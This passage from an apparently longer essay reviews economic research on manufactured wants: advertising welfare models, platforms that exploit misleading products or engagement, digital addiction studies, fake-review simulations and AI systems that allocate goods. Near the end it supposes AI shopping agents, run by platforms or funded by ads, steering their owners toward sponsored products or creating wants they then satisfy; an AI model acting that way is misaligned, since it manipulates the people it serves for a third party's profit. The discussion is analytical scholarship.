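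Even if the rule fails as a theory of well-being, it is a sensible way to decide what a seller may take credit for. When Tom already wants to watch a final on Saturday, showing him the match does him some good, and a library or broadcaster that serves existing tastes can reasonably take credit for that. But the platform that made him want darts can't use his enjoyment of the match as its only evidence that doing so was a good idea. This suggests that premise 3 is true of the decision to create a want and mostly false of the decision to satisfy one. In a market where the same $20 pays for both, we can't tell them apart by looking at the payment.

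### Judging an advertisement by two sets of tastes

Economists faced the same problem in working out whether a society has too much advertising. If an advertisement changes people's tastes, economists could judge it by the tastes people had before they saw it or by the tastes they had afterwards. Dixit and Norman tried both standards in *Advertising and Welfare* (1978).

In an invented example, a town has one cinema, and each visit costs the cinema $2 to provide. A woman who can go at most four times a month values her first visit at $10, the second at $9, the third at $8 and the fourth at $6. If the cinema has to charge the same price for every visit, it makes the most profit by charging $8. She goes three times, and the cinema makes a profit of $18.

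The cinema then spends $9 a month on advertisements aimed at her, which raise the value she puts on each visit by $3. Its best price is now $9. She goes four times, and the cinema makes $28, less $9 for the advertisements, so its profit rises by $1 to $19. Her gain is the value of her visits minus what she pays for them.

| Tastes used as the standard | Her gain before | Her gain after | Change for her | Change for her and the cinema together |
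|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her tastes before the advertisements | $3 | −$3 | −$6 | −$5 |
| Her tastes after the advertisements | $12 | $9 | −$3 | −$2 |
| Whatever tastes she has that month | $3 | $9 | +$6 | +$7 |

The campaign is profitable, but it leaves the two of them worse off by either set of tastes. It looks like an improvement only in the last row, where the standard changes halfway through. Someone who estimated her gain from each month's purchases without knowing about the advertisements would arrive at the figures in that row.

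The result in the row that uses her later tastes is surprising, because she now loves the cinema but is $3 worse off. The fourth visit is now worth exactly the $9 it costs her, so she gains nothing on it, and she pays an extra dollar for each of the three visits she would have made anyway. That money goes to the cinema, so it adds nothing to their combined gain. Since the cinema counts the $3 when it decides how much to advertise, it will advertise too much.

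Dixit and Norman found that this holds in a wide range of plausible cases, whether a market has one seller or several. They did not conclude that all such advertising is harmful. In the example, the result depends on the cost of the campaign. Below $4 a month, the campaign makes the two of them better off by both sets of tastes, because the cinema's high price had kept her from a fourth visit that was worth $6 to her and costs only $2 to provide. Between $4 and $7, it makes them better off by one set of tastes and worse off by the other. Between $7 and $10, it makes them worse off by both, but the cinema runs it anyway.

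Shapiro (1980), in a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that Dixit and Norman's result can fail when there is more than one consumer. Suppose Ann values the last seat at $10 and Ben values it at $5, so Ann gets it. If an advertisement raises Ben's value to $14, then by the new tastes the seat is worth $4 more to him than to Ann, and Dixit and Norman leave out the gain from giving it to him instead. The objection is correct, but the $4 gain exists only if we accept the new tastes as the standard, so anyone who doubts that Ben is better off for wanting the seat more will also doubt the gain.

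Advertising can leave buyers worse off whether we judge by their tastes before or after it. Steedman (2011), in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, describes two groups who trade fixed stocks of two goods. The sellers use up part of their own stock on advertising, which makes the buyers keener and raises the price. If the sellers end up with more of both goods, the buyers must have less of both, so the buyers are worse off by any tastes on which more is better. The result depends on special assumptions, including that the sellers can change the price only through advertising. Steedman opens with the economist Frank Knight's 1934 complaint that markets tend to "produce wants for goods rather than goods for the satisfaction of wants".

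In all these models, advertising reaches everyone in much the same way, as it did in newspapers and on television. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) models a seller who can choose how much to raise each person's valuation. In its example, scaled to dollars, people's valuations of a product are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and the product costs nothing to make. A seller who can't advertise charges $50, one who has to raise everyone's valuation by the same amount charges about $57, and one who can target each person charges about $82.

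The targeted campaign skips people who would already pay $82 and those who would cost too much to persuade. It raises what everyone in between is willing to pay to exactly $82. On Dai and Koh's assumptions about the cost of persuasion, everyone who originally valued the product at about $18 or more now buys it, which is 82% of people, compared with half before. The seller's profit roughly doubles, but buyers as a group pay more than the product was worth to them by their original tastes.

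They gain little even when judged by their new tastes. A person whom the campaign has made willing to pay up to $82 pays exactly that, so she gains nothing from the purchase. This gives premise 3 some support that doesn't depend on any theory of well-being, because a seller who can manufacture a want precisely can also charge the most the buyer would pay to satisfy it.

Real sellers can't persuade anyone this precisely, and competitors would limit the price. Dai and Koh also find that the same tools could help consumers. If whoever controls the advertising cares about buyers instead of profit, the best plan makes so many people willing to pay about $27 that the seller prefers to lower the price to that level. The people persuaded to buy are still worse off judged by their original tastes, but everyone who already wanted the product gets it for much less. A company that only wants profit has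 no reason to choose this plan, but Dai and Koh find that carefully designed limits on targeting and persuasion could still benefit consumers substantially. A tax on advertising or a ban could reduce the harm, but wouldn't leave consumers better off than if there were no advertising.

### When the advertisement is part of the product

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, avoid choosing between two sets of tastes by denying that tastes change. They treat an advertisement and what it advertises as complements, meaning that each is worth more with the other, like a printer and ink. People have always liked glamour, and an advertisement that makes a cinema seem glamorous gives them more of it when they go. This extends the approach of Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus* (1977), which used unchanging tastes to explain behaviour that seemed to show a change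 in tastes.

If this is right, there are no manufactured wants for premise 3 to discount. The woman who goes to the cinema gets a better evening for her money, and the last row of the table is the correct one, because it compares two products by the same tastes. In Becker and Murphy's theory, there can still be too much or too little advertising, depending on the circumstances.

In *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, the economist John Quiggin (2006) pointed out a gap in this defence. An advertisement can make shoes more attractive by making their owner feel like a basketball star, but it can work just as well by making people unhappy with the shoes they have. Both kinds of advertisement count as complements, and both raise sales.

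In the cinema example, if the advertisements make each evening out $3 more enjoyable, the woman ends up $6 better off than before. If they instead make each evening at home $3 more miserable, she pays the same for each visit and goes just as often, but ends up $6 worse off. Her payments measure only the difference between going and not going, so they can't show whether the advertisements widened it by making her evenings out better or her evenings at home worse.

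This also separates the two sides in the dispute over desires. Antifrustrationists in effect assume that every new want makes it worse to go without, while the friend who introduces you to a hobby hopes to make your weekends better than they were. Each is probably right about some wants. A child who sees that all her classmates have a certain phone may be much less happy without one than she was a month earlier, and getting one may make her no happier than she was then. Someone who discovers jazz usually doesn't suffer on evenings without it.

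Quiggin takes from Becker and Murphy's theory a test of whether an advertisement is a good or a bad. If it is a good, people will pay to see it, and if it is a bad, someone has to pay or force them to watch. He concludes that most of what we call advertising is a bad, since people generally put up with it for the sake of the programme.

The Facebook experiment complicates this, since users valued the site about as much with ads as without them. But that comparison can reveal harm from ads only if users know how ads affect them. If sofa advertisements make a man restless and he blames his old sofa, he won't ask to be paid for watching them.

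### Products that look better than they are

Some manufactured wants are bad for people for a simpler reason: the product isn't what they think it is. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that learns which products will make a good first impression. Its examples include mobile games such as *Candy Crush*, which attract players with polished graphics and easy early wins and then sell them extras.

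In the model, a product is either good or worthless. Buyers of a worthless product eventually notice, but if it is "glossy", they see no sign of this until the gloss wears off, which happens at some average rate. The platform can tell from data on similar customers which products are glossy for a particular user. She knows that glossy products exist but doesn't realise that the platform can identify them. The platform charges her whatever she expects the product to be worth.

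In an invented case, a product is worth $30 if it is good and nothing if it isn't. Half of all products are good, and none of these are glossy. Half of the worthless ones are glossy. The user can't tell good products from worthless ones, so she will pay $15 for any of them. Two-thirds of the products without gloss are good, so they are worth $20 on average and she gains an average of $5 when she buys one. She loses $15 when she buys a glossy one. If the platform knows no more than she does, she comes across three products without gloss for every glossy one, and on average she breaks even on her first purchase.

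Once the platform knows which products are glossy, its choice depends on how long the gloss lasts. If the gloss wears off quickly, the buyer will soon be disappointed, so the platform does better to steer her towards products that are probably good, and both gain from its data. If the gloss lasts for years, the platform does better to steer her towards the worthless product. As she keeps using it and nothing goes wrong, she becomes more confident that it is good, and the price she is willing to pay climbs from $15 towards $20. The platform makes more money, but she would have been better off if it had never had the data.

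Having more products to choose from can make this worse, although economists usually assume that more choice can't hurt anyone. In the example, the chance that at least one product is glossy is 44% with two products and 94% with ten. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding products harms the user when the gloss lasts long enough, the platform already has enough products, and she starts out roughly equally hopeful about all of them.

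The model depends on users never realizing what the platform knows. If they did, they would treat any unexpected recommendation as a warning, and the platform could no longer profit from its data in this way. The model also assumes that the data gives the platform no direct information about whether a product is good, which leaves out one of the main ways recommendations help people. Acemoglu and colleagues report that their main results hold when they relax this assumption.

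The harm here doesn't depend on premise 3, because the user's tastes never change. She wanted a good product all along and got a bad one because she lacked information, so the platform has failed her by her original standard. Tom has watched several hundred hours of darts and knows what he is paying for, so the model gives no reason to think his $20 is a mistake. The model may apply better to someone who has just paid for her first month with a companion chatbot, since the relationship-seeking chatbots that Kirk and colleagues tested lost some of their appeal within weeks.

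## What clicks and statements reveal about wants

If a platform shouldn't take credit for satisfying wants it created, somebody has to work out which ones it created. According to premise 4, a system that counts wants can't do this, because manufactured wants leave the same traces as any others. For example, the streaming company receives the same $20 a month from Tom as from a subscriber who grew up playing darts in her parents' pub.

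A record of wants can mislead in at least three ways. It may contain a forged signal, such as a fake review, with no want behind it. It may contain use that the person doesn't endorse, such as Nadia's scrolling after midnight. Or it may contain a want like Tom's, which he endorses but someone else created in him for profit. An investigator can expose a fake review by showing that the reviewer never bought the product. To learn that Nadia regrets her scrolling, someone has to ask her. Asking Tom doesn't help, because he will sincerely say he loves darts.

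### Two false ratings

Even forged signals can be hard to spot if there are few of them. In *Hijacking online reviews*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulated a rating site with 50 items, each with a true quality that users couldn't see. Honest users gave an item between one and five stars, with some random error. One malicious reviewer submitted only two ratings, giving five stars to the worst item and one star to the best. Later users arrived one at a time and picked an item to rate, with probabilities given by a version of the Boltzmann formula that used the displayed average rating in place of expected utility. At the middle setting ($\beta = 2.5$), a user was about 12 times as likely to pick an item as one whose displayed average was a star lower.

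The two false ratings noticeably distorted the site's averages and lifted the worst item many places in the ranking when no item had earlier reviews, but they added almost no error when each item already had five or ten honest reviews. For example, an item whose only rating is a false five stars displays an average of 5, while an item with ten honest ratings averaging two stars displays about 2.3 after one false five-star rating is added.

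Fujisaki and Yang also tried a broader attack, in which the reviewer gave false ratings to many items. It did less harm because it flattened the differences between items that steer later users. The more damaging attack is harder to detect with software that looks for bursts of suspicious ratings, since it uses only two false ratings. Users who preferred to rate items with low average ratings provided some protection. Having a tenth of users behave this way was enough to get most of the available benefit, though they were better at stopping the bad item's rise than at rescuing the good one.

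The simulation has one attacker, who strikes early, whereas real forgers can post thousands of reviews. But whether a review is forged is still a matter of fact. A shop can ask for proof of purchase, and a platform can check whether a person controls an account. The harder problem is that a forged signal can produce a real want. Someone who sees five stars may decide that she would like the item, and she will still want it after the rating is deleted.

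### Longer visits that are worth less

Nadia really does scroll past midnight, but a platform can still be wrong to infer that this makes her happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill it because the guest obviously likes chips, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host means well in both cases, and the platform in the paper's model likewise aims only to make its users happy. It goes wrong because it takes use as a measure of happiness.

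The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. Each item she watches is worth $\bar{v}$ on average to the forward-looking self, but watching it means giving up whatever else she could be doing, which is worth $W$. After each item, she still wants more with probability $q$ and has had enough with probability $1-q$. Even when she has had enough, she may keep watching, because each item has a probability $p$ of making her impulsive self move on to the next one before the forward-looking self can stop it. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's moreishness.

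A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, she watches $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $\bar{v} - W$ from each. In the second, she watches another $p/(1-p)$ items on average and loses $W$ on each, since she no longer gets anything from them. Adding the phases together gives

$$\text{items per visit} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{value of a visit} = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

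If the second figure is negative, the forward-looking self stays off the platform. The table shows invented cases with $\bar{v} = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| The feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Holds her interest longer still | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
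| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Even more moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | None, as she stays away | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the two ways of reaching ten items, though one is worth 10 to her and the other is worth nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform changes only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with no benefit. If the platform goes past that setting, she quits, and its data on visit length can't explain why its most engaged user suddenly deleted her account.

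A funnier video may be both harder to stop watching and more worth watching. In a version of the model where moreishness and value rise together, some moreishness can leave the user better off. A platform that penalized everything people find hard to put down would therefore penalize some content that is good for them. It would do better to gather other evidence, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even small amounts can help.

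The model also rests on the assumption that only the forward-looking self's opinion counts. Because the user's tastes never change in the model, the unendorsed use it describes involves no manufactured wants.

### How much use people would rather avoid

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, estimated how much use is of this kind. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily time limits for each app on their phones. Changes took effect only the next day, so someone who reached a limit usually couldn't lift it immediately.

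Participants weren't paid to set limits, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. Access to the limit-setting feature reduced average use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average for three weeks of access, which someone would have no reason to do if she wanted every minute she spent on Instagram.

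A second random draw decided who would receive $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 fewer minutes a day while the payments lasted, 19 fewer in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 fewer in the three weeks after that. This suggests that use is partly a habit, which weakens when people use the apps less.

Allcott and colleagues put both results into a model to estimate the effect of self-control problems, meaning that people use the apps more than they would have chosen in advance. They concluded that participants would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31% less, without such problems. This is more than the 22 minutes that the limits cut because, in the model, using the apps less also weakens the habit.

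The 48 minutes are part of a total of about 155, and nothing in the phone's log distinguishes them from the other 107. Subtracting a third from everyone's total wouldn't work either, because the amount varies so much between people. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The brief also warns against concluding that social media does more harm than good. It puts the annual loss from overuse at about $20 billion across American users, while estimates of what people gain from a single platform start at about $50 billion.

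Some of these numbers depend on the model, and the participants were volunteers recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads early in the pandemic. When the researchers reweighted the sample to look more like the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems grew.

A sceptic could also ask why a limit someone sets on Monday should override what they want when they are bored on Tuesday. They might have underrated how pleasant scrolling is when they set the limit. The participants' reports give some support for favouring the limit. People in both groups said that their use had moved closer to their ideal, and those who received payments reported slightly higher well-being. But the improvement was mainly in concentration, with no significant change in happiness or life satisfaction.

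### Tweets that people said they wanted

A person might be content with the time she spends on a feed and still dislike what it shows her. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person, for each tweet, whether she wanted to see others like it on Twitter.

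People rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher overall than the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated its political tweets lower than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm is on. Time spent therefore suggests a clearer preference for the algorithm than users' ratings do.

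These differences in ratings are small, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit also compared the algorithm's selections with a chronological set that the algorithm had influenced. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, and the later experiment on X's feed confirmed this.

### A platform that its users would pay to lose

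Asking people about their own use can also miss how they feel about the platform's existence. A student may be sure she wants to be on TikTok, given that all her friends are, and still wish it didn't exist.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied such cases in experiments with college students, who had money at stake in their answers. Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* gives figures for TikTok. Users valued four weeks of access at an average of $55 if other people's use stayed the same, and at $39 if fewer students on campus used it. The researchers then asked users how much they would need to be paid for everyone on campus, including themselves, to go without TikTok for four weeks. On average, users would instead have paid $24 for this to happen. Including students who didn't use TikTok raised the figure to $43.

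The answers are consistent. Suppose a student has the average user's values, and that four weeks with nobody on campus having TikTok are worth $0 to her. Four weeks with everyone using it, including her, are then worth −$24, and four weeks in which she alone gives it up are worth −$79, because quitting alone costs her another $55. It therefore makes sense for her to stay on TikTok even though she wants it gone. Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026) identify fear of missing out as a key reason students use these platforms. Galbraith's man who wanted a new car because his neighbour had one was in a similar position.

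Economists usually measure a platform's value to people by how much money they would accept to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. In an experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for example, Facebook users wanted about $31 to go without it for a month. Even if this figure is accurate, it may not be evidence that users are glad Facebook exists.

The campus experiments covered only students and short periods. Some of the $24 may also reflect what students thought was good for their classmates, rather than what they wanted for themselves. Still, changing the question switched the sign of the answer, so even a careful survey could give a badly wrong value for a platform if it asked only about each person's own use.

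### Two stories with the same numbers

Tom would pass all of these tests. He would set no limit on darts, say yes to every clip, and pay nothing to rid the country of the game. To find out whether his want was manufactured, we would have to know what he would have wanted if the feed had never shown him darts.

Tom's viewing history shows that he saw a clip, lingered, saw more clips and watched more of them. It doesn't show whether the feed created his love of darts or revealed a taste he already had. Luo and colleagues give the second explanation for the lasting effect of the bedtime videos in China. To find out which is true of Tom, we would need to compare his history with one in which he never saw the clips, and we can't observe that one.

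The model by Carroll and colleagues assumes this gap has been filled. The designer knows exactly how each of the system's actions would change a person and how the person would rate every action before and after the change. But the stories of Bob's conspiracy theories and Diana's personal trainer showed that the same numbers can describe influence that most people would condemn and influence that many would welcome, so no rule based on the numbers alone can tell the two apart.

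Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on an incomplete description of the two cases. Conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is mostly healthy, and a model that included those facts could treat the cases differently. But they doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant, especially for a system that influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once. They also acknowledge that their model can't directly express what a person thinks about the change itself. Diana might want to become someone who enjoys exercise, and a richer model could record that. Such a model would help less with Bob once he is converted, since he may be glad of the change too.

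Another approach is to look for a single "true" set of preferences behind a person's changing answers. Carroll and colleagues see two ways to attempt this. One is to correct the answers with a theory of human error, but nobody has an adequate one. The other is to ask people under ideal conditions, when they are calm, impartial and fully informed. The philosopher Roderick Firth, who judged moral questions by what such an ideal observer would think, held that the observer would have to be omniscient.

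The result is about whether influence is good, so it doesn't quite establish premise 4, which is about whether a system can detect that a want was manufactured. In the model, the designer already knows that the system converted Bob. The two stories show that this knowledge wouldn't settle how much his new want should count. If a gym made money from Diana's trainer, her love of exercise might also be a manufactured want, and many people would still be happy for her. Premise 4 has to rest on the more ordinary problem that real systems lack the history given in the model.

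### Recovering the missing history

A platform could recover part of that history by withholding some clips from people chosen at random. In an invented example, it takes 2,000 similar people and never shows darts clips to a random half of them. Two years later, 120 of the 1,000 people who saw the clips love darts, compared with 40 of the 1,000 who didn't. If the clips put nobody off, they created about 80 of the 120 fans. A welfare measure could then discount the group's spending on darts by about two-thirds. But nobody could tell whether Tom was one of the 80, so the experiment wouldn't justify discounting his want.

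Withholding also works badly when wants spread between people. Someone whose feed contains no darts may still pick up the hobby from a friend whose feed is full of them. As the TikTok experiments show, taking something away from one student can have the opposite effect on her to taking it away from the whole campus. Researchers could randomize by town or college instead, but they would need far more people.

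Records from before a person joined a platform would be simpler to use. If Tom's old library loans and television habits include no sport, the feed is more likely to have created his interest in it. But people's tastes also change as they get older, and an interest he had not yet discovered would not appear in those records. Some wants have no earlier record. *Baumol's Sawdust*, an essay from the Meaning Alignment Institute, suggests that people who grew up with dating apps may see them as simply how dating works and find reasons to prefer them. The companies then take each subscription as confirmation that they are giving people what they want.

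Carroll and colleagues use a baseline in which the system does nothing. This accounts for people growing up, but it isn't clear what doing nothing means for a feed. It could mean a blank screen, a chronological list or a random selection of videos, and Tom might have ended up loving darts under one of these but not another.

Asking people again after they have had time to reflect is the best way to separate Nadia's case from Tom's. Given the choice blindness experiments, the question should come well away from the feed.

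Considered answers have faults too. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated and built a new feed from the ten that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about as common. Even when they had time to think, people apparently wanted more content that agreed with them.

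This may be partly because the researchers had so few tweets to choose from, half of which an engagement algorithm had picked. Polite tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, which greatly reduced that hostility without adding more tweets from the reader's own side. The design is sensible, but it works by adding a judgement about what people ought to see.

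Evidence of who paid doesn't depend on anyone's memory or reflection. The logs of an advertising auction record the advertiser, the person reached and the price. But someone relying on these logs alone would suspect too many wants of being manufactured, because Meta's auction favours ads shown to people who are likely to buy, and many of them were going to buy anyway. They would also miss Tom's case, because no advertiser paid for his first darts clip; the platform picked it to keep him watching.

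Payment records are more useful when ads are also withheld from some people at random. The records show who stood to gain, and comparing people who were shown the ads with those who weren't shows how many sales the ads caused. Researchers could then ask buyers whether they had learned from the ad about something they were already looking for. Together, these methods would give a fair estimate of how much of the demand for a product its seller had manufactured.

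Only the platform can easily do this, because it holds the auction logs, controls who sees what and has a record of everything it has shown. A shoe shop has only its sales figures, and a government agency that adds up what people are willing to pay has little more, so premise 4 is close to true for them. For the platform, it is true of individuals like Tom but much less so of large groups. However, a company that earns money from manufactured wants has little reason to find out how many there are.

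## AI systems that allocate goods by human wants

An allocator is anything that distributes goods in response to wants, such as a market, a public agency or an AI system. If it can't tell manufactured wants from others, it may reward whoever manufactured them. This matters more when someone has a reason to change the wants it counts. Researchers have used people's stated preferences to design algorithms that allocate kidneys and donated food, but there is little money to be made from changing those preferences.

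### Kidneys and donated food

Someone who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to give one but isn't compatible. A kidney exchange matches patients in this position so that they can swap donors. In the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, algorithms help choose the swaps. Most exchanges give some patients priority, using weights that a committee picked.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried weighting patients by the public's preferences, but only to break ties. Suppose one patient has type A blood and a type B donor, while two others have type B blood and type A donors. The first patient can swap with either of the others but not with both. Two people get kidneys either way, so the weights decide which swap the algorithm picks. The method never gives up a transplant to favour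 a particular patient.

The researchers asked 100 people online which facts about patients a policy ought to consider. Age came up most often, followed by habits such as drinking and by general health. Another 289 people then chose between fictional patients who differed in these three ways. A healthy 30-year-old who seldom drank won 94% of the comparisons. A 70-year-old with the same health and habits won 56%, and a 30-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won about 44%. In simulations, the exact weights given to the patients made little difference as long as their order stayed the same. But the order mattered a great deal for patients in pairs that are hard to match, such as a type O patient with a type A donor.

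This was a proof of concept, and Freedman and colleagues say that a real exchange would have to involve doctors, policymakers and patients. It also shows how easily the wording of a question can affect the answers. The first survey mentioned age as an example of what a policy might consider, and 80 of the 100 people then named it. The researchers acknowledge that the example probably biased the responses. Nobody profited from the bias, so it didn't create a manufactured want, but similar wording could benefit a company that sold treatments to young patients.

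In Pittsburgh, a nonprofit called 412 Food Rescue chooses which of several hundred food pantries and similar organizations gets each donation. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, designed a system that lets the people involved vote on this. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes the voters as a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and staff. They can't vote on every donation, so each builds a computer model of their priorities to vote on their behalf. Each model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by the Borda rule, as *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains. With 300 pantries, each model's top-ranked pantry gets 299 points, the second gets 298, and so on down to zero. *WeBuildAI* reports that the process improved procedural fairness and that participants felt confident the models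 represented their beliefs.

A food pantry's representative has a reason to exaggerate its needs. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Under one of them, the system picks a participant at random for each decision and does what that person would do. Nobody can gain by lying, because a lie changes the result only when the system picks the liar, who then gets something she didn't want. But the rule ignores how strongly people feel. If 99 people mildly prefer one option and one person desperately needs the other, the system will nearly always choose what the 99 prefer. The researchers found that this did fairly little harm in survey data on kidneys and donated food, where people differed mostly in how strongly they held their preferences.

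Such a rule stops people from lying about their wants, but it can't stop others from changing those wants. If a campaign persuades a volunteer driver that one pantry deserves more food, she will truthfully say so. These two systems are fairly safe mainly because few people would pay for such a campaign.

### Agents that shop for people

Ordinary shopping involves far more money. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) consider AI agents that search for products, bargain over the price and pay on a person's behalf. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using a market, such as finding out prices and negotiating contracts, help explain how firms are organized. Agents could greatly reduce many of these costs.

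Agents may also be harder to sell to than people are. Shahidi and colleagues expect a capable agent to ignore nudges and exaggerated claims, and to choose a phone contract that fits how its owner uses her phone. Companies would then have more reason to make what people want and less to spend money persuading them. If this is right, agents would weaken premise 2 by making it less profitable to influence people at the moment they buy.

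An agent still has to find out what its owner wants. She may be unable to put her preferences into words, or it may misunderstand her. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and the speed of the sale, but a buyer may care about dozens of things. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could help people discover such preferences. A house-hunting agent might notice that a buyer keeps choosing houses with large windows near parks, and ask whether light and green space matter to her. Slides for a talk on the same work, by Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025), list "forming preferences" among the tasks consumers perform when they use a market. An agent that took over both this task and the buying could create a want and then satisfy it, as producers do in Galbraith's account.

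Whether an agent would have a reason to do so depends largely on who runs it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform provides for use on its own site. A person's own agent can compare Amazon with Walmart, though either shop might restrict its access. A bowling-shoe agent works more smoothly with the platform's systems but may steer customers towards products the platform prefers and make it harder for them to shop elsewhere.

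Even a person's own agent usually comes from a company. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could end up free and funded by advertising, like search and social media. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out that a satisfied customer can't see whether her agent had an incentive to promote sponsored products. Sellers will also try to influence the agents, and some already tailor their web pages to language models.

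An agent that is immune to advertising can't undo the effect of advertising its owner has already seen. Tom's agent might find him a cheaper darts package, but if it were faithful, it would have no reason to ask whether he should want one. Shahidi and colleagues also imagine agents that filter what people see online and remove material designed only to hold their attention. This could prevent some wants from being manufactured, but it would also give the company behind the filter much of the power a feed has now.

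### What a planner could know

In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek's best-known argument against central planning, made in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), is that no board could ever have that information. Much of it is local, short-lived or hard to put into words, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. The people on the spot know these things, so Hayek concluded that they should make the decisions, using prices to learn what they need to know about conditions elsewhere.

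Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this case in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that a head office can copy, and it lets the head office process far more of that data. In their model, $N$ local managers each look after one asset, such as a café, and headquarters can process $K$ of the assets. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's efforts by $\lambda$. If she worked without headquarters, her efforts would be worth a fraction $\alpha$ of what they are worth with it. When the managers are alike, central ownership produces more value than local ownership if

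$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With ten cafés, $\alpha = 0.3$, and a headquarters that can process only five of them, coordination must multiply the value of the managers' efforts by more than 2.73 for central ownership to be certain to do better. If AI lets headquarters process all ten, the threshold falls to 1.37.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence from companies. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. At Walmart, central managers replaced local ones in deciding what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the sector's sales in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Running a whole economy centrally would be a much larger step, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local. Predictions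 work less well when people's preferences are unusual, the law may require human oversight, and people may want a human judge or coach.

AI seems to answer Hayek's argument against central planning better on supply than on demand. A ship is half empty whether or not a planner records it, but a customer's fondness for peppermint ice cream, an example from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, partly depends on what the shop has been selling her. In a small example of this, the software that predicted demand for cookies at Mrs. Fields also determined when to stimulate it with free samples. Behavioural data can therefore make wants both more visible and more manufactured, because records that show who loves peppermint can also show who could be persuaded to want it.

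Central planning would also remove the competition between producers that Hayek relied on in his reply to Galbraith. AI could make Galbraith's problem more serious even if it solved the one Hayek raised in 1945.

Markets that depend on AI may share some of this weakness. The economist Daron Acemoglu points out in *Would AI-enabled communism work?* (2023) that the few large companies leading AI development are in the business of centralizing information. If most people get their information from these companies' systems, it isn't clear that markets will keep using dispersed knowledge as Hayek described.

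### An illustration with two goods

Suppose an AI allocator gives one item each to a hundred people and always picks the item with the highest total rating. Everyone rates good A at 6 and good B at 2, so everyone gets A, and total satisfaction is 600. B's maker then pays for a campaign that raises everyone's rating of B to 10. The allocator switches to B, and total satisfaction rises to 1,000 by the new ratings but falls to 200 by the original ones.

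The allocator is right to switch if only the new ratings count, because A would now give people 600 and B gives them 1,000, but it should have stayed with A if only the old ratings count. The reported gain of 400 comes from judging A by the old ratings and B by the new ones, which neither standard supports. The people who now rate B at 10 have a fair claim to it but, as with Tom and darts, their ratings can't show that the campaign was good for them.

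B's maker could have earned the switch by improving B. Suppose the campaign costs $2 per person, and improving B until people rate it at 7 without a campaign costs $3 per item. The maker makes $5 on each item before either expense.

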